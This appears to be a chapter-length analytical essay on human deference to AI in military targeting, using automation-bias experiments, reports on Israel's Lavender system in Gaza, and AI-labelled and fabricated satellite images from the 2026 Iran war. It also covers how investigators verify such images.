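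### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, judging by the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

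After the participant gave a first answer, a "team member" offered advice in about eight rounds out of nine, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. In the other rounds, the first answer stood. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and it was wrong about half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Participants did not know this and could not find out, because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

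Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right half the time, so it also contradicted their first answer half the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the advice supported, participants gave way in nearly half of all disagreements. This deference is less surprising because most participants were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following advice that is right half the time.

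People who did better in the practice rounds relied less on the algorithm. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer after its advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. People switched on the algorithm's advice 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but only 1.7 points more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested.

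Participants followed the human more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested and trained, and the algorithm more often when the adviser was supposedly still in training, so they had no general preference for the machine. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an untrained person.

### How deference varied with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it more than the first group but less than the second. They scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, based on how much the person had heard about AI, whether they had used it or could program, and their answers to two quiz questions.

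The results had roughly the expected shape. The estimated chance of switching on the algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, rose to 25% and fell to 16% at the top. The fall is less certain than the rise. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k + 1.289b − 1.547b²,

where p is the chance of switching, b the background score and k stands for everything else in the model. With p at 20% when b is 0, the curve reaches 16% only when b is 1, and the highest score anyone actually had was 0.86. There the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background at all. Few people were anywhere near the top: three quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of some 9,000 got both quiz questions right.

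The score at which switching peaks is also uncertain. In the simple averages, people with a score of about 0.2, near the middle of the sample, switched most often. The fitted curve, which adjusts for age, education and other differences, peaks at 0.42. An army could not tell from these results how much training would get its staff past the overconfident stage.

Switching answers after receiving advice can correct a mistake, so Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether the changes were improvements. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%. Someone who guessed and then switched blindly would score about 50%. This is better evidence for the value of knowing about AI than the switching curve, but the survey did not assign that knowledge to participants, so those who had learned about AI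 may also have been better at judging advice of any kind.

### West Point cadets and a matched public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

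The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice. In these rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, so accepting a wrong answer meant ignoring visible evidence.

| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which the person followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
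| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The fourth row is the most useful because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets accepted about one in 12 wrong recommendations, and the public accepted more than one in six. The true gap is probably wider, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and cadets gave more right answers. If both groups were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, the public switched about 35% of the time when wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, and cadets about 11%.

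Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public. The counts do not support this well. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the study counts 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, as rejections. But the cadets' first answers were usually right, so in most of these rounds the algorithm probably agreed with them and they had no reason to change anything. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only advice that contradicted the first answer. Yet 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with an algorithm's advice, make about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The aversion figure therefore seems to include many rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

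The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem, since anyone who followed it must have changed their answer. But the researchers acknowledge another limit, which is that the task could reveal errors of commission but not errors of omission, where the machine gives no alert.

### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions under pressure may have made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while in the public sample those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points. Cadets were also more likely than the public to call AI dangerous, and more likely to see many good uses for it.

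Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and whether it was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The description barely affected the matched public. A trainer would want cadets to consider testing, but doing so did not help in this experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

Knowledge of AI may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public. When the researchers controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, being a West Point cadet still predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, but none of those other factors did. The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public. On the curve fitted to the earlier survey, people defer most at almost exactly 0.41. The two studies calculate the score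 slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the cadets had enough AI background to be past the point where deference peaks.

Other differences could explain the gap. West Point selects its students, all the cadets attended an American academy while the public came from nine countries, and the public answered in 2022, before many people had used AI tools. A better test of training would randomly assign half of a class of cadets to a course on AI errors, then give the whole class the aircraft task. If training works, it would be a cheap safeguard. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system, so training can also make people more likely to defer to a machine.

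### A replica of a real targeting system

The largest of the military experiments used strike decisions instead of aircraft pictures. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

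Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether people would defer more to a machine or to a human analyst.

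This comparison is a good test of algorithm aversion, which means treating a machine worse than an equally good human, but a weaker test of automation bias. Suppose participants see 100 recommendations to strike the wrong building and approve 40 when the source is a human officer but 30 when it is software. They are averse to the algorithm, but they have still approved 30 wrong strikes that the software recommended. To measure such mistaken approvals, researchers need recommendations they know to be wrong, as in the aircraft task. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives an error rate for the recommendations.

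Officers who prefer human sources can still approve far more targets from a machine if it recommends enough of them. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved every human target and rejected half of the machine's, they would still approve more than 90 machine targets for each human one. Shereshevsky considers this growth in lawful targets a more profound risk than deference, though the argument is theoretical and the experiment did not test it.

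### What explanations change

The second experiment in *Black Box Warfare* added explanations. A reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier's post, describes them as three pieces of source data shown with each strike scenario. According to the abstract, such features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap between human and machine sources. Both accounts could be true if the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

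Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are correct. Suppose that without explanations officers accept 60 of 100 correct recommendations and 30 of 100 wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 75 and 45, officers have become more trusting but no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. If the figures instead become 75 and 20, officers are judging better. Either result could occur alongside a narrower gap in acceptance between human and machine sources.

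The kind of explanation probably matters a great deal. An officer who is given a list of source data can check it, and can ask for more if a target was identified from a single phone record. A sentence generated by the same model that made the mistake may only make the mistake more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. Simplistic explanations and mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

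### Twenty seconds for each name

Accounts from Gaza describe deference to a machine rather than aversion to it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

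Common Dreams quotes an officer, identified by +972 as B., who described spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day. At first the officers checked whether the machine had made a mistake. Later they checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from the person's voice. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human" beyond approving the machine's selections.

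The officers knew that Lavender made mistakes. According to a copy of the article kept by the AI Incident Database, the error rate was about 10%, and the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. Checking for a man's voice catches few such mistakes. If ten of every 100 marked people were marked by mistake and two of those ten were women, an officer who did the check perfectly would still approve the other eight.

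The 20 seconds covered only the identification. B. said a bombing was still subject to an examination of collateral damage, so the whole decision to strike could have taken much longer. This helps reconcile the reports with Kahn and colleagues, who write in a footnote that initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were likely incorrect. They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute the problem to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But if later reviewers looked only at the building and the likely civilian deaths, nobody after B. would have checked again whether the man was a militant.

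### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian, which had received Abraham's material before publication, that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and to assess each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm.

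The dispute resurfaced in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Shor named after the army's acronym for collateral damage. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on conversations with 24 Israeli military or intelligence whistleblowers, whose identities it protects. The army answered on 1 October that AI had never independently selected targets to strike. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the army also said most of the interviewees knew only the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest.

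Much of this reply concerns what the rules required, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. An analyst ordered to make an independent examination can spend 20 seconds on it, and an army can still truthfully say that a person identified every target. The objection that interviewees saw only the early stages also does little to weaken B.'s account, because identifying the person is one of those stages.

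The army's description of Lavender directly contradicts an account in the NZ Herald that is based partly on people who worked on the systems. In that account, Lavender gives each Palestinian a percentage score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group. The army says it does not make predictions about individual people. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The army has published no log of how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected, and either figure would help considerably to settle the question.

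### Time pressure and volume

Shortage of time alone does not explain the difference between the experiments and the accounts from Gaza. The public and the cadets had even less time than B., ten or seven seconds for the first identification, yet the cadets rejected most wrong advice. Ten seconds was enough to check a clearly visible aircraft's tail against a guide, but establishing whether a man belongs to an armed group might take hours, far longer than the 20 seconds B. had.

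The high volume of targets in war adds to the pressure, and participants in a survey of ten aircraft faced no such pressure. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's own count of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. Many of these targets did not come from Lavender. Ben Daniel, a strong critic of the war, also recounts an Israeli newspaper's report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, when told that 1,500 targets had been struck in two days, asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?"

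If the accounts are accurate, the army had time for checks longer than 20 seconds and chose not to require them. Checking fifty names takes 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take a little over four hours, which fits into a shift, although B. may have had other work. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in another comment on Schneier's post, puts the number of people Lavender identified in the early weeks at more than 37,000. Giving each of them five minutes would have taken about 3,100 hours, or just over two weeks for 20 officers working ten hours a day.

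Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders and is not automation bias in the operator. An officer who skips the raw intelligence because the army has approved the list may be following orders. B.'s description of checks that faded over time sounds more like automation bias. The experiments could not have produced either pattern, because no commander gave participants a policy and ten rounds are too few for checking habits to fade.

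### Advice that is usually right

The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and Lavender was reportedly wrong about a tenth of the time. This changes what a sensible person should do. Let h be the chance that the person is right and a the chance that the adviser is. If there are two possible answers and their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree the chance that the adviser is right is

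a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

A cadet who is right 77% of the time should ignore an adviser who is right 50% of the time, because in a disagreement the adviser has only a 23% chance of being right. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, that chance rises to 73%, and the cadet should usually switch to the adviser's answer. The cadets' reluctance to switch was appropriate with the adviser they had, but with a better one they would have got more answers right by switching more often.

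A probably correct identification is still a poor reason to kill someone. The rule for closing a target's file, which weighs the harm of each kind of error, also applies here. If killing the wrong person is 20 times as bad as sparing a militant, an officer needs to be more than 95% sure, and a system that is wrong in a tenth of cases does not provide that certainty on its own. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that other intelligence should corroborate an identification unless the model's certainty is near 100%, and hopefully even then.

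A usually reliable system also makes people less watchful. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has carefully checked 30 names and found nothing wrong has less reason to check the next one as carefully.

Researchers have a practical reason for making advice wrong so often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 8% and 18% in the West Point study, they need about 180 wrong recommendations in each group. That takes about 360 decisions per group if half the advice is wrong, and about 1,800 if a tenth is wrong. The smaller experiment shows how people treat advice that is often wrong, but armed forces buy systems that they hope will usually be right.

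### Feedback and consequences

Participants in the aircraft task had five practice rounds with correct answers, but an officer who approves a man's name may never learn whether he was a militant, because the strike kills him and often destroys the evidence. The Israeli army says that it assesses the aftermath of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents, but these cover only a small part of a campaign with 15,000 targets in its first 35 days. Officers would also need to hear which of their own identifications had been wrong before they could adjust their trust in the system.

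The lack of real consequences in a survey could bias the results in either direction. Participants may be more careful in reality because a mistake would kill someone. They may also present themselves as more careful in a study than they would be at work, as another reader suggested under Schneier's post. According to the reader who described the explanations, people in *Black Box Warfare* who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Vengefulness could have been far stronger in October 2023, just after Hamas had attacked southern Israel, than in an experiment.

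The division of work may also have removed the cue that made people cautious. In the experiment, aversion was strongest when participants expected high collateral damage, so they must have had that information when they decided. B. checked a man's identity before collateral damage was examined. An officer in that position sees a name and hears a voice, but may not know that the man is at home with his children. The people who later consider the children may not know that software chose the name. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from a machine. Every participant in the experiments knew when a judgement was a machine's, and people who lack that information cannot discount the judgement on those grounds.

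For these reasons, the experiments do not refute the officers' accounts. The experiments are better evidence of how individuals respond to a clearly labelled recommendation. If the accounts are accurate, they show how an institution can make that response matter less, but not that most soldiers trust machines too much. A trial could connect the two by inserting names or images known to be wrong into an ordinary shift during an exercise and counting how many are approved each hour.

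### From aircraft pictures to damaged buildings

Only the two aircraft studies required people to interpret images, and those images were simple, with three features to compare against a guide and two possible answers. *Black Box Warfare* showed people strike scenarios and asked them to approve or reject each one. None of the three studies was designed to test professional imagery analysts. Horowitz and Kahn argue that low-ranking personnel do this kind of identification and have no reason to differ from the public. But cadets behaved differently from the public in their own follow-up, and an analyst with ten years' experience might differ from both groups.

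Among members of the public, people who were good at the task relied less on the algorithm. If the same holds for analysts, an experienced one would probably resist a false "destroyed" mark on a building with a plainly intact roof. Experience would help much less where smoke covers the roof or the damage is two floors down. The analyst would then have little evidence to check the machine's answer against, like a participant in a harder round with a feature completely hidden.

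Algorithm aversion could also have different effects in damage assessment than in strike approval. In *Black Box Warfare*, a person who distrusted the software withheld approval for a strike. An assessor who distrusts a "destroyed" mark keeps the file open, which may lead to new imagery or a needless second strike. An assessor who distrusts a "not destroyed" mark may close the file on a target that still works. An experiment would therefore have to report results for wrong "destroyed" and wrong "not destroyed" marks separately, because an average could hide a dangerous tendency in one of them.

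Such an experiment would also need buildings that the detector had left unmarked, since that is where errors of omission occur. Researchers could give analysts pairs of images from before and after an attack, use ground inspections to establish the true damage, and record both where the analysts looked and what they concluded. Half the analysts could write down their own judgement before seeing the detector's marks. The aircraft studies always collected a first answer before giving advice, which may have made people more willing to stand by what they had seen, whereas most damage-assessment software puts its outline on the image from the start.

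## Labelled and fabricated satellite pictures in the Iran war, and how investigators check them

People who looked at satellite pictures of the Iran war in 2026 didn't know the right answers, unlike the researchers in the aircraft experiments, who had chosen the pictures themselves. Some of the war pictures were real images on which a Chinese company, MizarVision, had used AI to label American aircraft and missile batteries. Others were fakes, made with an image generator, that showed wrecked American bases.

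MizarVision's labels mainly concern target identification, while the fabricated pictures concern damage. If a detector marks the rubble in a fabricated picture, the detection matches the picture. The error is that the picture itself is fake, so this isn't a false positive in the usual sense.

### What MizarVision's labels claim

MizarVision was founded in 2021 and operates no satellites. It runs AI software on images from other sources and publishes them with objects outlined and labelled. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the firm is not part of China's military but holds a certification the military requires of its suppliers.

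Many labels give a type and a number. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* describes an image of Al Udeid air base in Qatar from 26 February, two days before the war, with labels for one KC-135 tanker, two C-130 transports and about seven attack helicopters. FlightGlobal reports labels for seven E-3 radar planes and two E-11 communications jets at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Another post tracked a patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the Arabian Sea and said it was "suspected of providing protection" for an American aircraft carrier. The aircraft's purpose was inferred, and that inference could be wrong even if the aircraft was labelled correctly.

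Some of these labels are much easier to get right than others. An E-3 has a large radar dome on its back that is easy to see from above, while an E-11 is a converted business jet and looks much like other business jets.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for MizarVision's labels or documented a wrong label. This doesn't show that the labels are accurate. To check them, an outsider would have to know which aircraft were on the tarmac, and the US Air Force has little reason to help. In the nearest comparison, the data company Innodata asked nine general-purpose models to count aircraft in 300 satellite image chips and sort them into seven categories. The results "split cleanly in two", and the models did well on the counting. MizarVision may use specialised software that is better or worse at identifying aircraft types.

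Journalists could attempt a partial audit of the labelled pictures by checking them against aircraft that ground photographs or flight trackers place at a base on a known day. This would reveal missed and misnamed aircraft but not most invented ones. Decoys would be even harder to detect. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed images of the bases for The Washington Post, thought that American commanders might have made emptied locations look occupied.

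It is not even certain who wrote some of the labels. FlightGlobal took several from an X account that was created in January and first posted on 24 February. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat and has disowned every X account in its name. One impostor account, also created in January, put the firm's logo on a fabricated picture of burning oil facilities in Qatar. DW does not say whether this was the account FlightGlobal quoted. An impostor could also have copied genuine posts, so anyone judging the firm by a label found on X should first find the same label on Weibo.

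### Whose satellites took the pictures

MizarVision says it uses both Western and Chinese commercial sources but will not name the source of any particular image. In February, Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, quoted Hu Bo, a maritime scholar at Peking University, as "100% sure" that the recent images of American forces came from American and European satellites. Hu said that the viewing angle and time of an image indicate roughly where the satellite was, and that public orbital data show which satellites were there. Hu also said the images were as sharp as those that Western companies sell.

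In April the House Select Committee on China (2026) went further and named Airbus as the likely source. Its evidence was a simulation of satellite coverage for one labelled image of Prince Sultan Air Base. The simulation checked, at each moment over 48 hours, whether any of four Airbus satellites was in position, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight. It found one window of about ten hours each day.

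Ten hours is most of the daylight in Saudi Arabia in late February, so the simulation shows that Airbus could have taken the image but does little to single it out. The committee reached Airbus partly by elimination. It relied on Hu to rule out Chinese satellites and on a denial from Planet Labs, an American imaging company, to rule out Planet's. Vantor, the other large American provider, also denies selling to Chinese entities, but The Washington Post thought some of MizarVision's images appeared to be Vantor's.

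Pekingnology later wrote in *The Select Committee on China Finds Something to Like in Pekingnology* that the committee had "independently corroborated" Hu's judgement. The corroboration was only partly independent, because the letter quotes Hu as one of its reasons. The committee added its own argument about the resolution of Chinese cameras.

### Whether Iran used the labels

On 27 March Iranian missiles and drones hit Prince Sultan Air Base, destroying an E-3 and damaging at least five KC-135s. The committee notes that MizarVision had labelled both types of aircraft there. Iran may have used the labels, but it had other ways to find the aircraft. Russia was giving it targeting information, according to The Washington Post. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also bought a Chinese-built satellite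 whose AI was trained to identify military targets. The E-3 had also repeatedly parked in the same spot on an unprotected taxiway.

American defence intelligence says that Iranian forces use MizarVision's images, according to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*. The Chinese outlet Newsgd calls such claims baseless in *Does a Chinese company disclose U.S. military information?* The United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision in May, but on narrower grounds than the public accusations. In its *Fact Sheet*, the U.S. State Department says that another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, "provided satellite imagery to Iran", but says only that MizarVision "published open-source images" of American activity.

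### The fake picture of a radar in Qatar

On 28 February the Revolutionary Guards said they had completely destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, then posted two satellite pictures on X as "before" and "after" views of the site. DW counted more than 950,000 views of the post, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* says the picture reportedly gained millions of views across social media.

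Fact-checkers exposed it mainly by finding the original image. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of individual vehicles. The pair therefore showed the wrong country, and the "before" picture was more than a year old. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape and new structures had appeared, which bombing does not cause. The debris also repeated in patterns unlike those of a real blast.

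A second fake of the same radar circulated at about the same time. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, compared it with satellite images and a 2017 artist's drawing of the radar. No image-analysis software was needed to spot the fake, because it had one octagonal antenna, while the real installation has three round ones on a much larger building.

A real satellite image from 3 March appears to show damage to part of the radar, according to ABC News (2026). Photographs taken on the ground later showed burnt components and wiring, but The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from them whether the radar could be repaired. The base in Bahrain had also been damaged. Someone who learned only that the pictures were fake might have concluded that Iran had missed, which was probably wrong. The claim that the radar was "completely destroyed" still went beyond the evidence, which supported partial physical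 damage and left the functional damage unknown.

### A procedure for checking a picture

Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can obtain, and their methods for satellite pictures have much in common. In practice they go back and forth between these steps:

1. Find the original image and its date. A reverse image search can turn up earlier copies, and Google Earth keeps dated images of most places. If the picture is older than the event, it cannot be evidence of the event.

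2. Match fixed features, such as runways, road junctions and the outlines of large buildings. Vehicles move, so an exact match of parked cars suggests that two pictures come from the same moment.

3. Compare earlier and later satellite passes. The earlier ones show whether the damage was already there, and the later ones show whether a dark patch was a hole or only smoke.

4. Look for a second sensor or footage from the ground. Infrared can reveal burning that is hard to see in ordinary colours, and a photograph from the street can show a broken wall under an intact roof. The second source may change the assessment instead of confirming it, as drone images did for many buildings in the hurricane audit by Manzini and colleagues.

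5. Look for evidence against the claim. For a collapsed hangar, that means checking for a demolition crew, an accidental fire or an older strike, and asking what the picture would look like in each case.

6. Publish the uncertainty along with the finding, and keep what is visible apart from what it is taken to mean.

A Human Rights Watch (2026) caption for an image of the naval compound at Minab, where missiles hit the school, illustrates the last step. The caption gives the image's date and provider. It reports "at least eight" impact sites, which leaves room for others that the image does not show, and describes damage as "consistent with" an explosion at that point. It separately describes blast or fire damage to neighbouring buildings.

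### 128 pictures from Iranian media

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) describes how The Washington Post applied much of this procedure to 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. Reporters confirmed that each image showed the place in its caption, then compared it with free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite and, where possible, sharper ones from Planet. They verified 109 images and left out the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign of manipulation in any of the images.

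The final count was 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American sites. Where the reporters had no sharp image of their own, they counted one structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. This made an overcount less likely but probably led to an undercount. Two outside analysts checked the work. US Central Command disputed experts' description of the damage as extensive but gave no specifics.

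The check showed that the images were real, but Iran had chosen which ones to publish. Cancian concluded from the images that the attacks were precise, because there were "no random craters indicating misses". A government that wants to advertise its hits would leave out pictures of such craters. The reporters also searched Planet's images and found ten damaged structures that Iran had not shown, so the published set was incomplete even for hits. Estimating how many weapons missed would require base images that neither side had selected.

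### How Airwars grades an incident, and what the Berkeley Protocol asks

Investigators who collect hundreds of reports need a consistent way to record how good each one is. Airwars gives every incident one of these grades:

| Grade | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A belligerent has accepted responsibility for harming civilians |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a belligerent was probably active nearby |
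| Weak | Usually a single source |
| Contested | Sources blame different belligerents |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, or another party was most likely responsible |

An incident receives the top grade, "confirmed", only if the military responsible admits to it, however strong the other evidence is. The deaths of the two cousins at Barisha do not qualify, because the American military maintains that it harmed no civilians there. An incident graded "fair" may therefore have very good evidence behind it, and a count limited to "confirmed" incidents partly measures how willing armies are to admit mistakes.

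Airwars records the accuracy of the location separately, on a scale that runs from an exact spot through a nearby landmark or neighbourhood to a whole village or town. If witnesses agree that a strike killed a family but place it only in a town five kilometres across, a satellite image of a crater somewhere in that town is weak support for their account. Investigators could also match two families' reports to the same crater.

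The Berkeley Protocol, published by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets non-binding standards for online investigations whose results may go to court. Under the protocol, investigators should plan the search, assess the risks to the people involved, consider more than one hypothesis and document each step so that others can follow it. When they collect a picture, they should save the web address, the time, the surrounding page and the collector's name. They should also compute a hash, a short code derived from the file that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.

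A hash proves that a file is the same one the investigator saved, but not that the picture is genuine. The Tehran Times fake would also have had a valid hash. The protocol therefore treats verification as a separate task with three parts: checking who published the item, examining the file's technical data, and comparing the content with other evidence. Preserving fakes still matters because posts can disappear. The account that impersonated MizarVision, for example, has been taken down.

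### Testing chatbots on holiday photographs

Geolocation means finding where a picture was taken. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how the world champion of a geolocation game does it. He starts with roads and electricity poles, which tend to be consistent within a country, then narrows the search using vegetation and architecture. Vision-language models can do something similar in seconds. Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, has tested them three times.

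In 2023 it tried Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard. Bing imitated the steps researchers take but could not locate images by itself, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists that republished the test.

In the second test, in June 2025, Bellingcat tried 20 models on 25 of its staff's travel photographs, for 500 trials in all. The photographs came from every continent and included cities and countryside with few recognisable features. Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, was the control. OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed best. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that only a few ChatGPT models beat Google Lens, and not by much.

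Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports. It dropped five photographs that had appeared in the earlier article, because the models might have picked up the answers there. Each answer on the remaining 20 received a score from 0 to 10, with 10 for a correct and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or trail, and 0 for no attempt. Google's AI Mode did best overall.

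That scale suits a researcher who wants leads, since a guess does little harm if somebody checks it. It is less suitable for choosing a tool to verify claims, because an answer of "I don't know" gets the lowest score. Models that fail in different ways can also have the same average. One that names the exact place half the time and otherwise scores 2 averages 6, and so does one that always gets the right region but never the town. The first model's confident wrong answers would be more dangerous in a report on a strike.

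Both 2025 tests used peacetime photographs taken at ground level and models that newer ones have since replaced, so they do not show how well a current model would locate a satellite picture of a bombed base. Neither test included questions about damage. A separate 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review is more relevant to fakes because chatbots had to identify a picture's date and photographer as well as its location. They did best on location, worse on the date and worst on the photographer. Grok correctly identified a flood photograph as European but placed it in Venice instead of Spain, and a model that gets the place wrong tends to get the date wrong too.

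In a remark quoted by Willison (2025), Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the models to an electric whisk. They make the job faster, but "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff". Geolocations are often easy to check. If a model names a street, an investigator can compare the junctions in the picture with those on a map, without needing to know how the model arrived at the name.

Software that judges whether a picture is AI-generated is harder to check because it returns only a score, not a detail such as a street that an investigator can look up. A tool called ImageWhisperer rated a fake picture of burning oil fields in Qatar as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence. A visible watermark from Google's Gemini in the corner of the picture was much better evidence. DW warned that such tools produce false positives, and when the base rate of fakes is low, most flagged images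 can be real. Suppose a tool flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine images. If two of the 128 Iranian images had been fake, the tool would have flagged probably both fakes and about 13 genuine ones.

### When the companies withhold the images

Several steps of the procedure need sharp, recent images, which were hard to get for much of 2026. Less than two weeks into the war, at the US government's request, Planet began withholding images of the region taken after 8 March. Vantor had imposed limits earlier but said they followed from its own policies, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). That article summarises a New York Times essay by Zach Toombs and Ollie Ballinger, who developed the radar test for damaged buildings. They found that the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. By November, Planet had restored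 some access.

Human Rights Watch used a Planet image of Minab dated 4 March. If the missiles had hit the school ten days later, no one checking Iran's account could have obtained such an image from Planet. Free satellite data was still available, but Sentinel-2 pixels are at least ten metres wide, which is enough to confirm that a warehouse burned but too coarse to count holes in a roof.

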